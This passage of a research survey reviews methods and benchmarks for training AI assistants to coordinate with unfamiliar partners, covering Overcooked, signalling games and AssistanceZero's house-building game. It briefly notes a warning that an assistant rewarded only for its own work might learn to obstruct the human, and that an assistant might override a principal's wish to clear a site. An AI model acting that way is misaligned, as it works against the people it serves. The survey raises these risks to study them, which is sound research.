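These results show that hidden rewards are flexible enough, but not which ones a developer should sample. The proof of the theorem starts from the true distribution of human policies, which the developer doesn't know. With 100 states, six actions and probabilities in steps of a tenth, the proof's upper limit on the number of policies in the grid is 11⁶⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰⁰. The proof may also need a separate reward for every action in every state, while the sampler has eleven weights. The result doesn't cover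 people who learn during the game or remember the agent's earlier mistakes, because their choices depend on more than the current state.

A reward that reproduces someone's behaviour may not describe what they want, because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. This isn't a problem when the aim is only to generate varied partners.

### The tomato lover

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, an agent trained only with partners who cook onions spoils the soup of a partner who prefers tomatoes. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the long walk to the tomatoes takes more time than the faster cooking saves.

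Yu and colleagues measured the damage with two scripted partners. One carries tomatoes to the pots and wanders about when the pots are full. The other spends half its time doing this and the other half trying to deliver soup. They compared their agent with agents from fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training and trajectory diversity, an older method that rewards partners for playing out the game in different ways:

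| Training method | Partner only adds tomatoes | Partner adds tomatoes and delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 16 | 178 |
| Maximum entropy | 20 | 180 |
| Trajectory diversity | 23 | 165 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 278 | 235 |

A score of 278 is about fourteen soups per game, compared with about one for the older methods. The older methods did much better with the second script, probably because it starts fewer tomato soups that the agent can spoil.

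Hidden-utility self-play had a much smaller advantage where tastes and points conflicted less sharply. With human proxies in the onion-only kitchens, it scored 300 in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 292 for the best older method. It roughly matched maximum-entropy training in the other two kitchens. In Many Orders, which also accepts a mixed soup, it scored 318 with the partner who only adds tomatoes, compared with 226 to 283 for the older methods. It had no advantage there with the partner who also delivers.

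The Distant Tomato result needs an important qualification because Yu and colleagues trained the agents with reward shaping, a common technique that gives extra points for useful steps. In this kitchen, an agent got 10 points for fetching a tomato when its partner wasn't holding one and an unfilled pot contained only tomatoes. It got another 5 for placing a tomato in a way that kept the soup's full value, and lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The agent therefore had a direct incentive to finish someone else's tomato soup but not to start its own.

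In the other kitchens these extra points fell to zero by the end of training, but in Distant Tomato they fell only to half their initial value. Fetching a tomato and adding it to a partner's soup still earned 7.5 points on top of the game's reward. Yu and colleagues say all the methods used this shaping, but an agent whose partners cook only onions would seldom be able to earn the tomato bonuses. The experiment can't show how well the agent would have done on soup points alone.

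### New behaviour, familiar taste

Yu and colleagues say on their project page that the agent achieves this result because it can recognise the other player's intention. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears from the scores.

The scripts were new to the agent. Yu and colleagues measured how far each partner's event frequencies were from those of the most similar other partner. In Distant Tomato, this distance averaged 1.90 for the scripts and 0.70 for the training partners. But the rewards they sampled could easily produce a liking for tomatoes. Two thirds of the possible weights for picking up a tomato are positive and none are negative, and a third of the weights for putting one in a pot are positive. On average, 8 of the 36 sampled partners would be rewarded for both. The agent very probably trained with several such partners, so the test shows that it can handle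 a familiar preference in a partner who behaves differently, but not that it can work out one that was absent from training.

The agent may not have needed to infer a preference. An agent that never adds an onion to a pot containing tomatoes, and serves any soup that is ready, would do well with the partner who only adds tomatoes. It would only need to look at the current state of the pot, and could ignore everything the partner had done before.

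A better test would examine the agent's behaviour while the pots are still empty. If its partner has walked past the onions and is heading for the tomatoes, an agent that infers its partner's goal should avoid putting its own onion in a pot. For that goal to be new to the agent as well, developers would have to train it without any partners that prefer tomatoes.

### One response for each group of partners

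Later work often uses a milder version called random reward shaping, in which partners keep the game's reward and also get a random bonus or penalty for each kind of event. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) draws these amounts from a normal distribution. Their typical size is 0.15 points for dropping an item on a counter or picking one up from it, and 0.5 for picking up a plate, compared with 20 for a soup. But a partner with typical bonuses for both counter events could earn about 60 points in a 400-step game by repeatedly dropping an onion and picking it up again, as much as for three soups.

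Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained on a large population often settles on one compromise policy instead of adapting. They illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. Each Alice has her own code, but Bob learns the true number after every round, so he can work the code out. In their experiment, a single Bob trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as a more explicitly adaptive method, but fell behind as the pool grew. A perfect best response would have kept adapting, so the problem was that the network failed to learn one.

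Their solution is to group the partners and train one specialist agent for each group. They put two partners in the same group if swapping their original teammates lowers the score only slightly. Other networks predict what the current partner will do next, such as taking an onion from the pile. One is trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. The system uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to those of the network trained on all the partners.

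Trained with ten partners and tested with ten it had not trained with, this system matched or beat a single agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens. It did so in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. When Ni and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the Counter Circuit kitchen, both approaches improved, but the specialists gained more.

This is type-fitting by design, since the system can only choose from a fixed list of specialists. Ni and colleagues use "intention" to mean the partner's next use of an object, which can be the same for people with quite different goals. The average score changed little when they replaced their 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions. The same random procedure also generated both the training and held-out partners, so many held-out partners probably resembled one of the groups.

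*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares sampled rewards with older ways of building a population of training partners. It describes three ordinary best-response agents, one trained with fictitious co-play partners, one with maximum-entropy partners and one with 24 partners whose rewards were sampled. Paired with 12 held-out partners whose rewards were also sampled, the agents scored 289, 336 and 640 respectively in a ring-shaped kitchen. The difference was much smaller in a more open kitchen, where they scored 427, 437 and 470. The test favours the third agent because its training partners came from the same family as the test partners.

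The paper's own method, TALENTS, also sorts partners into groups, and it can reassign a partner to a different group during a game. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 648 after training on partners with sampled rewards and 596 after training on fictitious co-play partners. The ability to switch between responses thus made up for most of what the older fictitious co-play population lacked. But *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent generalises only to teammates who behave like those in its training data. Held-out partners of this kind remain a standard test, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also uses them.

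### Randomized social preferences

The idea of sampling rewards to make agents respond to one another is older than hidden-utility self-play. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used it to stop selfish agents from betraying each other. All the players were learning, and all their rewards changed from one episode to the next. A random matrix T set how much each player cared about the others' points:

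r′ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = 1.

Each player saw only a noisy version of T, so it couldn't be sure whether another player was a friend and had to judge from what that player did.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this encourages agents to watch each other. In Baker's version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other loses 2. Let x be the weight a player gives to the other's points, and 1 − x the weight it gives to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4 − 6x. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 6x − 2 and defecting is worth 0. In a single round, cooperating is therefore better whenever x is above one third, whatever the other player does. Because x is sampled at random, the training games include some players who favor cooperating and others who favor defecting.

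Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each player cares only about its own points. Agents trained without random preferences always ended up defecting. Those trained with them cooperated with each other, and defected more against a player who always defected than against one who always cooperated. This reciprocity also depended on uncertainty, since it never appeared when players in training shared their points almost equally and knew it. In a survival game with enough food for two of the three players, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition.

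These agents learned to respond to signs of friendliness, but they used this ability to protect their own rewards. They would be a poor model for an assistant, which shouldn't retaliate when its principal does something unhelpful. Baker also warns that players who copy each other's last move may never recover from a single mistake.

### When goals may not overlap

Taylor-Davies and colleagues study agents that have to decide whether cooperation is worthwhile in the first place. Each player has a set of goals that earn it points. If G_agent and G_partner are the two players' sets and G_solo contains the goals that one player can achieve alone, the goals worth pursuing are

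G* = G_agent ∩ (G_partner ∪ G_solo).

Suppose the agent is rewarded for collecting apples, and large apples are worth more but take two players to collect. If its partner is also rewarded for apples, the agent should go for the large ones. If the partner is rewarded for plums, the agent should pick small apples by itself.

The tests cover three conditions, in which the partner shares all of the agent's goals (full overlap), some of them (partial overlap) or none of them (no overlap). One task is a foraging game with three kinds of fruit. In the other, two players can meet at a corner of a grid, and each corner is worth 1 point to some players and nothing to others. A player can also go to the centre alone for 0.2 points.

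Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. It first learns how to pursue goals by imitating recorded play from hand-written agents, without labels for those agents' goals. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared it with a standard learning algorithm and two methods that model the partner.

GRILL had the highest average return in every condition of both tasks, though all the methods had similar returns in the corner game when goals overlapped. When goals didn't overlap, all the methods did considerably worse in that game, and the standard algorithm went to the centre less than 30% of the time. In the foraging game, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time in all three conditions. The other agents also tried to collect fruit that earned them nothing, or large fruit that their partner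 had no reason to help with. GRILL's main mistake was being too cautious, and it missed chances to cooperate slightly more often than the other agents did. Some of its lead may come from learning from two million steps of recorded play, although Taylor-Davies and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of experience.

In most of these experiments the agent sees a noisy cue about its partner's goals, so it doesn't have to infer them from behaviour alone. The cue has a number near 1 for each goal the partner has and near 0 for each one it doesn't. Rounding a single reading to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, would give the wrong answer about once in 80 times at the usual noise variance of 0.05, and about three times in ten at a variance of 1.

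Taylor-Davies and colleagues used this cue to measure when modelling the partner helps. They added a network that learns to predict the partner's next action and passes its summary of the partner's behaviour to the part of GRILL that chooses goals. In the foraging game, this raised average return by 5.5% at the usual noise level, 95.2% at a variance of 1, and 142.6% when they removed the cue.

This is better evidence of goal inference than the tomato result, because the benefit of watching the partner grew as the direct information about its goals disappeared. The percentages may exaggerate that growth, since the version without the extra network probably scored lower as the cue got worse, which would make the same gain in points a larger percentage. All the goals also came from the same short list of fruit used in training.

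## Simulations in which the assistant is paid in the partner's hidden goal

In design (c), the assistant earns the same reward as its current partner. Training maximises

Σ_θ P(θ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) | πᴴ(· | ·, θ), πᴿ ].

Unlike in design (b), θ appears inside the reward, so an assistant with one fixed aim loses points whenever its partner wants something else.

### Recipes, fruit and gems

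For years researchers could solve these games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. One obstacle was the amount of computation exact planning required. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game where a person and a robot can each add one ingredient per turn. Both earn 1 point if they make the recipe the person had in mind. A joint plan needs a rule for what the person would do for each possible recipe. If there are four recipes and the person has four options per turn, the planner must consider 4⁴ = 256 such rules at each step, each combined with the robot's options.

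Malik and colleagues sped up the planning by using the fact that the person knows the recipe. For any plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate the person's best action directly instead of searching through all the rules. This cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.1 seconds with three recipes. The older method ran out of memory with four.

In the resulting solutions, the person teaches the robot. Suppose the meal is either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat, which both need. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because the soup also contains bread and adding some could mislead the robot. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the person wants a sandwich.

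Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant by reinforcement learning instead. The assistant shared a small grid with a simulated principal that was told which of two kinds of object to collect, such as lemons or plums. Both players gained 1 point for each correct object and lost 1 point for each wrong one. The principal was a second network that learned alongside the assistant, as in self-play.

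When the principal lost points for moving, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a principal trained to work alone, and the assistant earned most of the total. With an assistant that had no memory, the pair scored 2.0. In another version, each player could see only the neighbouring cells. The assistant followed the principal until the principal's choice of object revealed the goal, then collected objects on its own. In a third version, the assistant learned to ask whether to collect an object by moving into the principal's view. The principal answered by stepping towards the object only if they should collect it.

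These signals were partly private conventions. In some tasks, the assistant learned the goal from the principal standing still, which a real person might do for many reasons. Woodward and colleagues noticed that pairs from different training runs used different opening moves, and they suggested training with a population of principals to prevent this. Their main tests used new arrangements of the objects but the same two goals.

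A later system avoids private conventions by planning with an explicit model of how people act and speak. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested it on puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. If the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, the system uses the gem they seem to be heading for to infer which key they mean. On average it gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.31 when it used only the person's actions and 0.55 when it used only their words. But it checks every possible goal in turn, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes impractical when there are too many.

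### A house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues made the set of goals far too large to list. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, two players share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both can move, place blocks and break them. Only the partner sees a plan of the finished house.

The reward is based on edit distance, d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the house θ. Each step earns

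R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct placement or removal therefore earns 1 point and an incorrect one costs 1 point, whichever player makes it.

There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the houses in the experiments come from a much smaller collection. Participants in an earlier project had built whatever houses they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit and set some of the collection aside for testing.

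Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The resulting assistant built 0% of the test houses. A block with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. Early in training, the assistant's guesses are nearly always less likely than that to be correct, so it learns not to build. It then has little chance to discover that some of its guesses could have been good. The partner's actions also affect the shared reward, which makes the assistant's contribution harder to measure.

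PPO did slightly better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right kind of block. With both changes, and without memory, the assistant built 7% of the house. But they warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the human from building so it can do the work itself. The reward would still depend on the human's hidden plan, so an assistant can infer that plan correctly and still have an incentive to get in the way.

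### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires a way to determine the result of each move and whether it is good. In the building game, the result depends on what the partner does next and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero has to predict both the result and the reward.

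Its network takes in the history h of the game so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head, π(aᴿ | h), gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head, V(h), estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head, p(θ | h), gives the probability of each kind of block, or of empty space, at every location in the finished house.
- The human-action head, p(aᴴ | h), predicts the partner's next action.

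Before acting, the assistant runs a series of short simulations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each one has five steps:

1. Choose the assistant's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried.
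2. Draw an action for the partner from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. Work out the new state from the rules of the game, and use the goal head to estimate the reward. If the goal head gives a location an 80% chance of being stone and a 20% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
4. Continue from the new state until the search reaches a situation it hasn't explored. The value head then estimates the reward from there onward.
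5. Use the total to update Q for every action along the path.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations per move, then picks an action at random, strongly weighted towards those tried most often in the search. Each simulated move by the partner is added to the history, so the goal head updates its predictions during the search. The search can therefore favour waiting if the partner's next move is likely to reveal something useful.

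The assistant plays 256 games in parallel. After every 64 steps, it pauses them and adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a measure of error with five terms:

L = λ₁ D(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ D(p ‖ p_old) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h).

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the λs are weights. The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices. In the second, G is the reward the players went on to earn, so this term makes the value head more accurate. The third and fifth terms penalise the network for giving low probability to the true house and to the partner's actual next action, respectively. The training program uses the true house to correct the goal head but never gives it to the network as an input.

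The fourth term is meant to reduce overfitting. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to fit too closely to the houses it had seen most recently, which is a form of type-fitting. A game can last 1,500 steps, so the same house may stay in play for more than 20 rounds of training, which probably makes the problem worse. The term penalises large differences between the head's current prediction, p, and the prediction it made when the game was played, p_old. Its weight rises from 0 to 30 during training. In a separate comparison, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% without this term, but the error margins were about 5 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

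### Results on unseen houses

Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated the assistant in 1,000 games on test houses, with a partner trained to imitate human players. Working alone, this partner finished 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. Together, the partner and the assistant finished 80%, and the partner placed or broke 158 blocks. The assistant built 27% of the house.

The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the policy head choose every action. The search was therefore important for producing good examples during training, but by the end the network had learned to help without it.

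Without memory, the assistant's contribution fell from 25% to slightly below zero, so it did about as much harm as good. This suggests that a good assistant needs to follow how the house develops over time. However, the version without memory could still see which player had last changed each location, which gave it some evidence about the partner's plans. It may have failed partly because its network was harder to train.

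### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models as training partners. Two were pure reward-maximisers that learned to build houses alone, using PPO or AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of 18 games by five people, who played half of the games alone and half with help from an experienced player. One model imitated the solo games, one the assisted games and one both.

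The last three models combined planning with imitation, using a method called piKL. Each ran a tree search for moves that would bring the house closer to completion, while an imitation model guided the search towards moves a person would be likely to make. A single setting controlled how much weight imitation got. The model built faster than people do when the weight was too low, and more slowly when it was too high.

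The table compares one or two models of each kind with the recorded players. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions people took when playing alone.

| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
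| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximisers built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors put it in situations unlike those in its recordings. Planning corrected the slow building with little loss of accuracy.

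Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model, for 100 games per pairing. In most pairings, the partner did less work than it would have alone, and the pair finished at least as much of the house. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximisers did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best.

A likely reason is that a reward-maximiser's moves are too informative. If a partner almost never misplaces a block, the assistant can treat every block as reliable evidence of the plan. The same assistant will then infer too much from the behaviour of a partner who makes mistakes or pauses.

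For their remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model that was based on all the recordings. Alone, it placed or broke 245 blocks and finished 90% of the house. With an assistant trained on it, it placed or broke only 179, and the pair finished 93%. They also tried two imitation-based assistants. One predicted the partner's next action and took it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The other was further adjusted to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings. Each built less than 3% of the house. The second is a weak comparison because it had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from.

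### New houses in a familiar style

These results are good evidence that the assistant can infer goals it never met in training. If it had identified the most similar training house and built that one, it would have lost a point for every block that differed. The goal head predicts each location separately, so it gives every possible house a nonzero probability. This avoids the problem in the juice example, where the agent could never consider a drink missing from its list.

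The clearest sign that the assistant infers the player's goal is how it responds to corrections. In one recorded game from Laidlaw and colleagues, it had built a stone wall one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. It had evidently taken the correction to be about the height of the whole wall. This is a selected example, and a count of how often the assistant extends a correction this way would be stronger evidence.

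But the test houses resembled the training houses, and the average includes blocks that nearly any house would need. To isolate the blocks that required inference, researchers could start two games with the same foundation but different plans and measure how soon the assistant's choices diverge. A harder test would use goals outside the collection, such as a bridge or a statue.

The same limit applies to deference. Because every principal in training wanted a house, an assistant that learned to serve its principal would earn the same reward in training as one that learned to build the house its principal had in mind. If someone wanted to clear the site and leave it empty, the first assistant would help them clear it, while the second might keep adding walls.

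### New ways of pursuing a goal

A partner can have a new goal, meaning a value of θ that was absent from training, or a new way of acting, meaning a change in πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the rule that turns a goal into actions. For example, someone might want an ordinary cottage but first mark out the rooms with temporary blocks. An assistant trained only with partners who placed permanent blocks could mistake the markers for walls and build on them, even if it had practised on that exact cottage.

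Malik and colleagues isolated the second kind of change in their cooking game, with the same four recipes throughout. They varied how the robot expected the person to behave and how the person actually behaved. The person either taught the robot, by taking its likely response into account, or acted as if cooking alone. In each case the person either always chose the best action or sometimes made mistakes. The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe:

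| Person's actual behaviour | Robot expects a teacher | Robot expects a teacher who errs | Robot expects a solo cook | Robot expects a solo cook who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts alone | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts alone, with errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour affected success much more than the robot's expectations did. With a person who acted alone and made mistakes, a robot that expected exactly this succeeded in 48% of games, only 7 to 12 percentage points more than the other robots. Some of the remaining failure is unrelated to inference, because a person who adds the wrong ingredient may ruin the recipe whatever the robot has inferred. With people who taught, expecting an error-prone solo cook reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 75%.

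AssistanceZero's main results cover only new goals, because the assistant was trained and tested with the same human model. The test that paired every assistant with every model used unseen houses, so in 56 of its 64 pairings both the goal and the partner were new to the assistant. But the partners were not very varied. Six of the eight models came from the same 18 recordings, and the other two were the reward-maximisers, which people resemble least. The piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing, so their planning never leads them to teach the assistant deliberately. The assistant did later help 16 real people, who presumably differed from the model in many ways.

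Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a single human model with memory can represent a mixture of people. For instance, it can keep playing clumsily after a clumsy start. But with recordings of only five people, the mixture can't be very broad.

Work from 2026 has mostly extended one side of the problem or the other. On the goal side, *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that must generate its own hypotheses about which two coloured blocks a person wants to bring together, instead of choosing from a list. The paper scores the helper by how much faster the person finishes. The helper saves little time if it waits too long for evidence, and it can delay the person considerably if it commits to the wrong pair too early.

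In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) study an assistant that offers suggestions to an imperfect user. Its model of the user's behaviour has adjustable parameters for whether the user accepts a suggestion and what they do otherwise. Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant in a small artificial environment, including cases where those parameters were wrong. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that chat assistants trained with role-playing language models were competitive only when tested with the same simulated user they had trained with.

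*On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026) comes closest to combining the two. It proposes testing whether an assistant can correct people's mistakes when both the task and the kind of mistake are new, and describes this ability as largely unexplored.

Laidlaw and colleagues' game already has most of what such an experiment needs. Developers could set aside some houses and human models, then draw one of each independently from the rest for every training game. They could then test the assistant with a new house, a new model, and both together. If it did well with each change alone but failed with both, it would probably have learned to recognise familiar builders and familiar houses without learning how a person's actions reveal what they want.

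## Benchmarks with unfamiliar partners

Researchers who propose a training method usually also choose the partners that test it. They often create the training and test partners with the same procedure and change only the random seed, which may have little effect on how the partners behave. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared groups of Overcooked partners from separate self-play runs and found that they behaved alike. Maximum-entropy partners behaved alike even when their network designs and training settings also differed. An agent can therefore do well with partners it has never met and still be unable to work with partners who behave very differently from those it trained with.

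Low scores are also hard to interpret. If a team serves only two soups, the agent may have failed to adapt, or its partner may be so clumsy that no agent could have done better.

### Cross-play and normalised scores

In cross-play, researchers run a training method S times and pair agents from different runs. Run i produces one policy for each position in the game, πᵢ¹ and πᵢ². The scores J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) fill a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and scores between strangers everywhere else. The two averages are

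SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²) and XP = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²),

and the gap is SP − XP. Suppose three agents each score 200 with their own copies. Two of them happen to walk round the kitchen the same way and also score 200 together, but neither can work with the third. XP is then 67, although no pair scores anything close to that.

A few weak agents can also lower the cross-play average, even when no conventions clash. In one version of the code that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. Those three would be in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. To limit this problem, the researchers discarded every version whose self-play score was too low, which removed 11 of 22.

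Weak partners need a different correction. The normalised score divides what the agent achieves with a partner by what a best response to that partner would achieve:

J(π, πᴿ) / J(π, BR(π)).

Suppose a best response could score 200 with a skilled partner and 40 with a slow one. Two agents might compare like this:

| | With the skilled partner | With the slow partner | Average score | Average normalised score |
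|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 160 | 12 | 86 | 55% |
| Agent Y | 120 | 36 | 78 | 75% |

Agent X makes more soup overall, but it fails the slow partner almost completely. The normalised score gives both partners equal weight, which seems right for an assistant that should help any partner it works with.

### Test partners with sampled preferences

The ZSC-Eval benchmark generates its test partners much as hidden-utility self-play generates training partners, by sampling a weight wₖ for each kitchen event φₖ. Each partner also earns the game's score r:

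r_w = r + Σₖ wₖ φₖ.

At most three events have nonzero weight. One partner might gain 10 points for picking up a dish and lose 20 for delivering a soup, so it prefers to leave deliveries to its teammate. Wang and colleagues train each candidate alongside a teammate that earns only the game's score, and keep this teammate as an estimate of the best response to the candidate. They drop candidates that can't complete a delivery even with that teammate.

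They then choose a subset of partners whose best responses differ. For each best response i, they count how often each event occurs and put the counts in a vector θᵢ. They look for a subset whose matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, has a large determinant. For example, two cooks who carry onions by different routes both need someone to serve. If the vectors count onions carried and dishes served, both best responses might be (0, 1), which gives a determinant of 0. Replacing one carrier with a cook who only serves changes the vectors to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and raises the determinant to 1. The final set has 20 or 30 partners, including less skilled copies from earlier in training.

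Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods in nine kitchens. The methods performed similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the standard layouts. They differed much more in kitchens with several recipes, the only ones where a larger training population clearly helped. The methods also had lower normalised scores with skilled partners than with less skilled ones. This difference may not show in raw scores, because a skilled partner makes plenty of soup even with a poor teammate.

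Wang and colleagues checked the benchmark against people by collecting valid results from 145 participants, who played with the agents in two kitchens. The table shows how closely three kinds of test partner reproduced the human ranking of five methods. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
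|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The self-play agent ranked last with every kind of test partner, so the comparison is mostly about the order of the other four agents. If those four were ordered at random, the correlation would still be at least 0.90 one time in six. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants.

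ZSC-Eval also has a form of the problem it was meant to solve, because its test partners resemble the training partners of hidden-utility self-play. That method came first in 48% of the benchmark's rankings, more often than any other. The similarity can't explain all of this lead, because hidden-utility self-play also came first when paired with people in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, it came second in the benchmark and third with people.

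The test partners have preferences, but the benchmark score depends only on the number of soups delivered. An agent can frustrate its partner without lowering the score, provided the soups are still delivered. Since the designers know each partner's reward function r_w, they could also report how much reward the partner earned under it, which would better measure whether the agent had helped.

### Equal training for every method

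A new method may beat an old one because its developers tuned it more carefully or trained it for longer. The software library *JaxAHT* (September 2026) makes fairer comparisons practical by running the whole training process on graphics processors. Its developers estimate that it trains 300 agents with one common method about 95 times as fast as older code.

The developers compared methods on five tasks: two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, the kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and a small version of Hanabi. They tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and picked the best using a separate set of partners. Every method that creates its own partners then trained for the same total number of steps, 195 million on most tasks and 390 million in Coordination Ring.

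ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious co-play's strong result is surprising because researchers designed many later methods to fix its weaknesses. The developers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled training less strictly. Changing the settings alone made a large difference to a method's score, so a badly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is.

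Fictitious co-play and CoMeDi still meet some test partners of the kind they trained with. Some test partners follow scripts and some derive from human play, but others come from ordinary self-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. Another method, COLE, was often the weakest overall but did best with self-play partners, and the developers infer that its training population resembled them.

*JaxAHT* also tests whether an agent benefits from an explicit model of its partner. It compares three agents with memory, two of which (LIAM and MeLIBA) also learn a compact summary of the partner from the interaction so far. The summaries made almost no difference in Level-Based Foraging and markedly lowered scores in small Hanabi. But MeLIBA did much better than the agent without a summary in the two Overcooked kitchens.

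The developers suggest this is because Overcooked partners have distinct roles, such as carrying onions or serving, and each role needs a very different response. In the other games, memory alone may be enough, and learning the summary may interfere with learning to score. Even if this hypothesis is right, MeLIBA's advantage comes from recognising its partner's role, since all the players share the same goal.

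The comparison also exposed a flaw in normalised scores. The developers had estimated each partner's best response by training a new agent with only that partner for 10 million steps. Some other agents scored higher with the partner than this new agent did, so it was not a true best response. The developers think agents trained with many partners had learned skills that were hard to discover with only one, though those agents had also trained for longer.

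Underestimating the best possible score makes an agent look better than it is. If the true best score is 150 and the estimate is 100, an agent that scores 90 gets 90% instead of 60%. The developers raised an estimate whenever an agent exceeded it, but nobody knows how much too low the remaining estimates are. The same problem affects training methods that rely on estimated best responses, such as BRDiv.

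### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Gessler and colleagues trace much of the failure in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions, and conclude that the game is a poor test of coordination.

A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need a convention for which button to press, because every button gives Bob the answer. But a Bob trained by self-play has seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lights, so he fails when a new Alice presses a different button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random guesses correctly with every partner.

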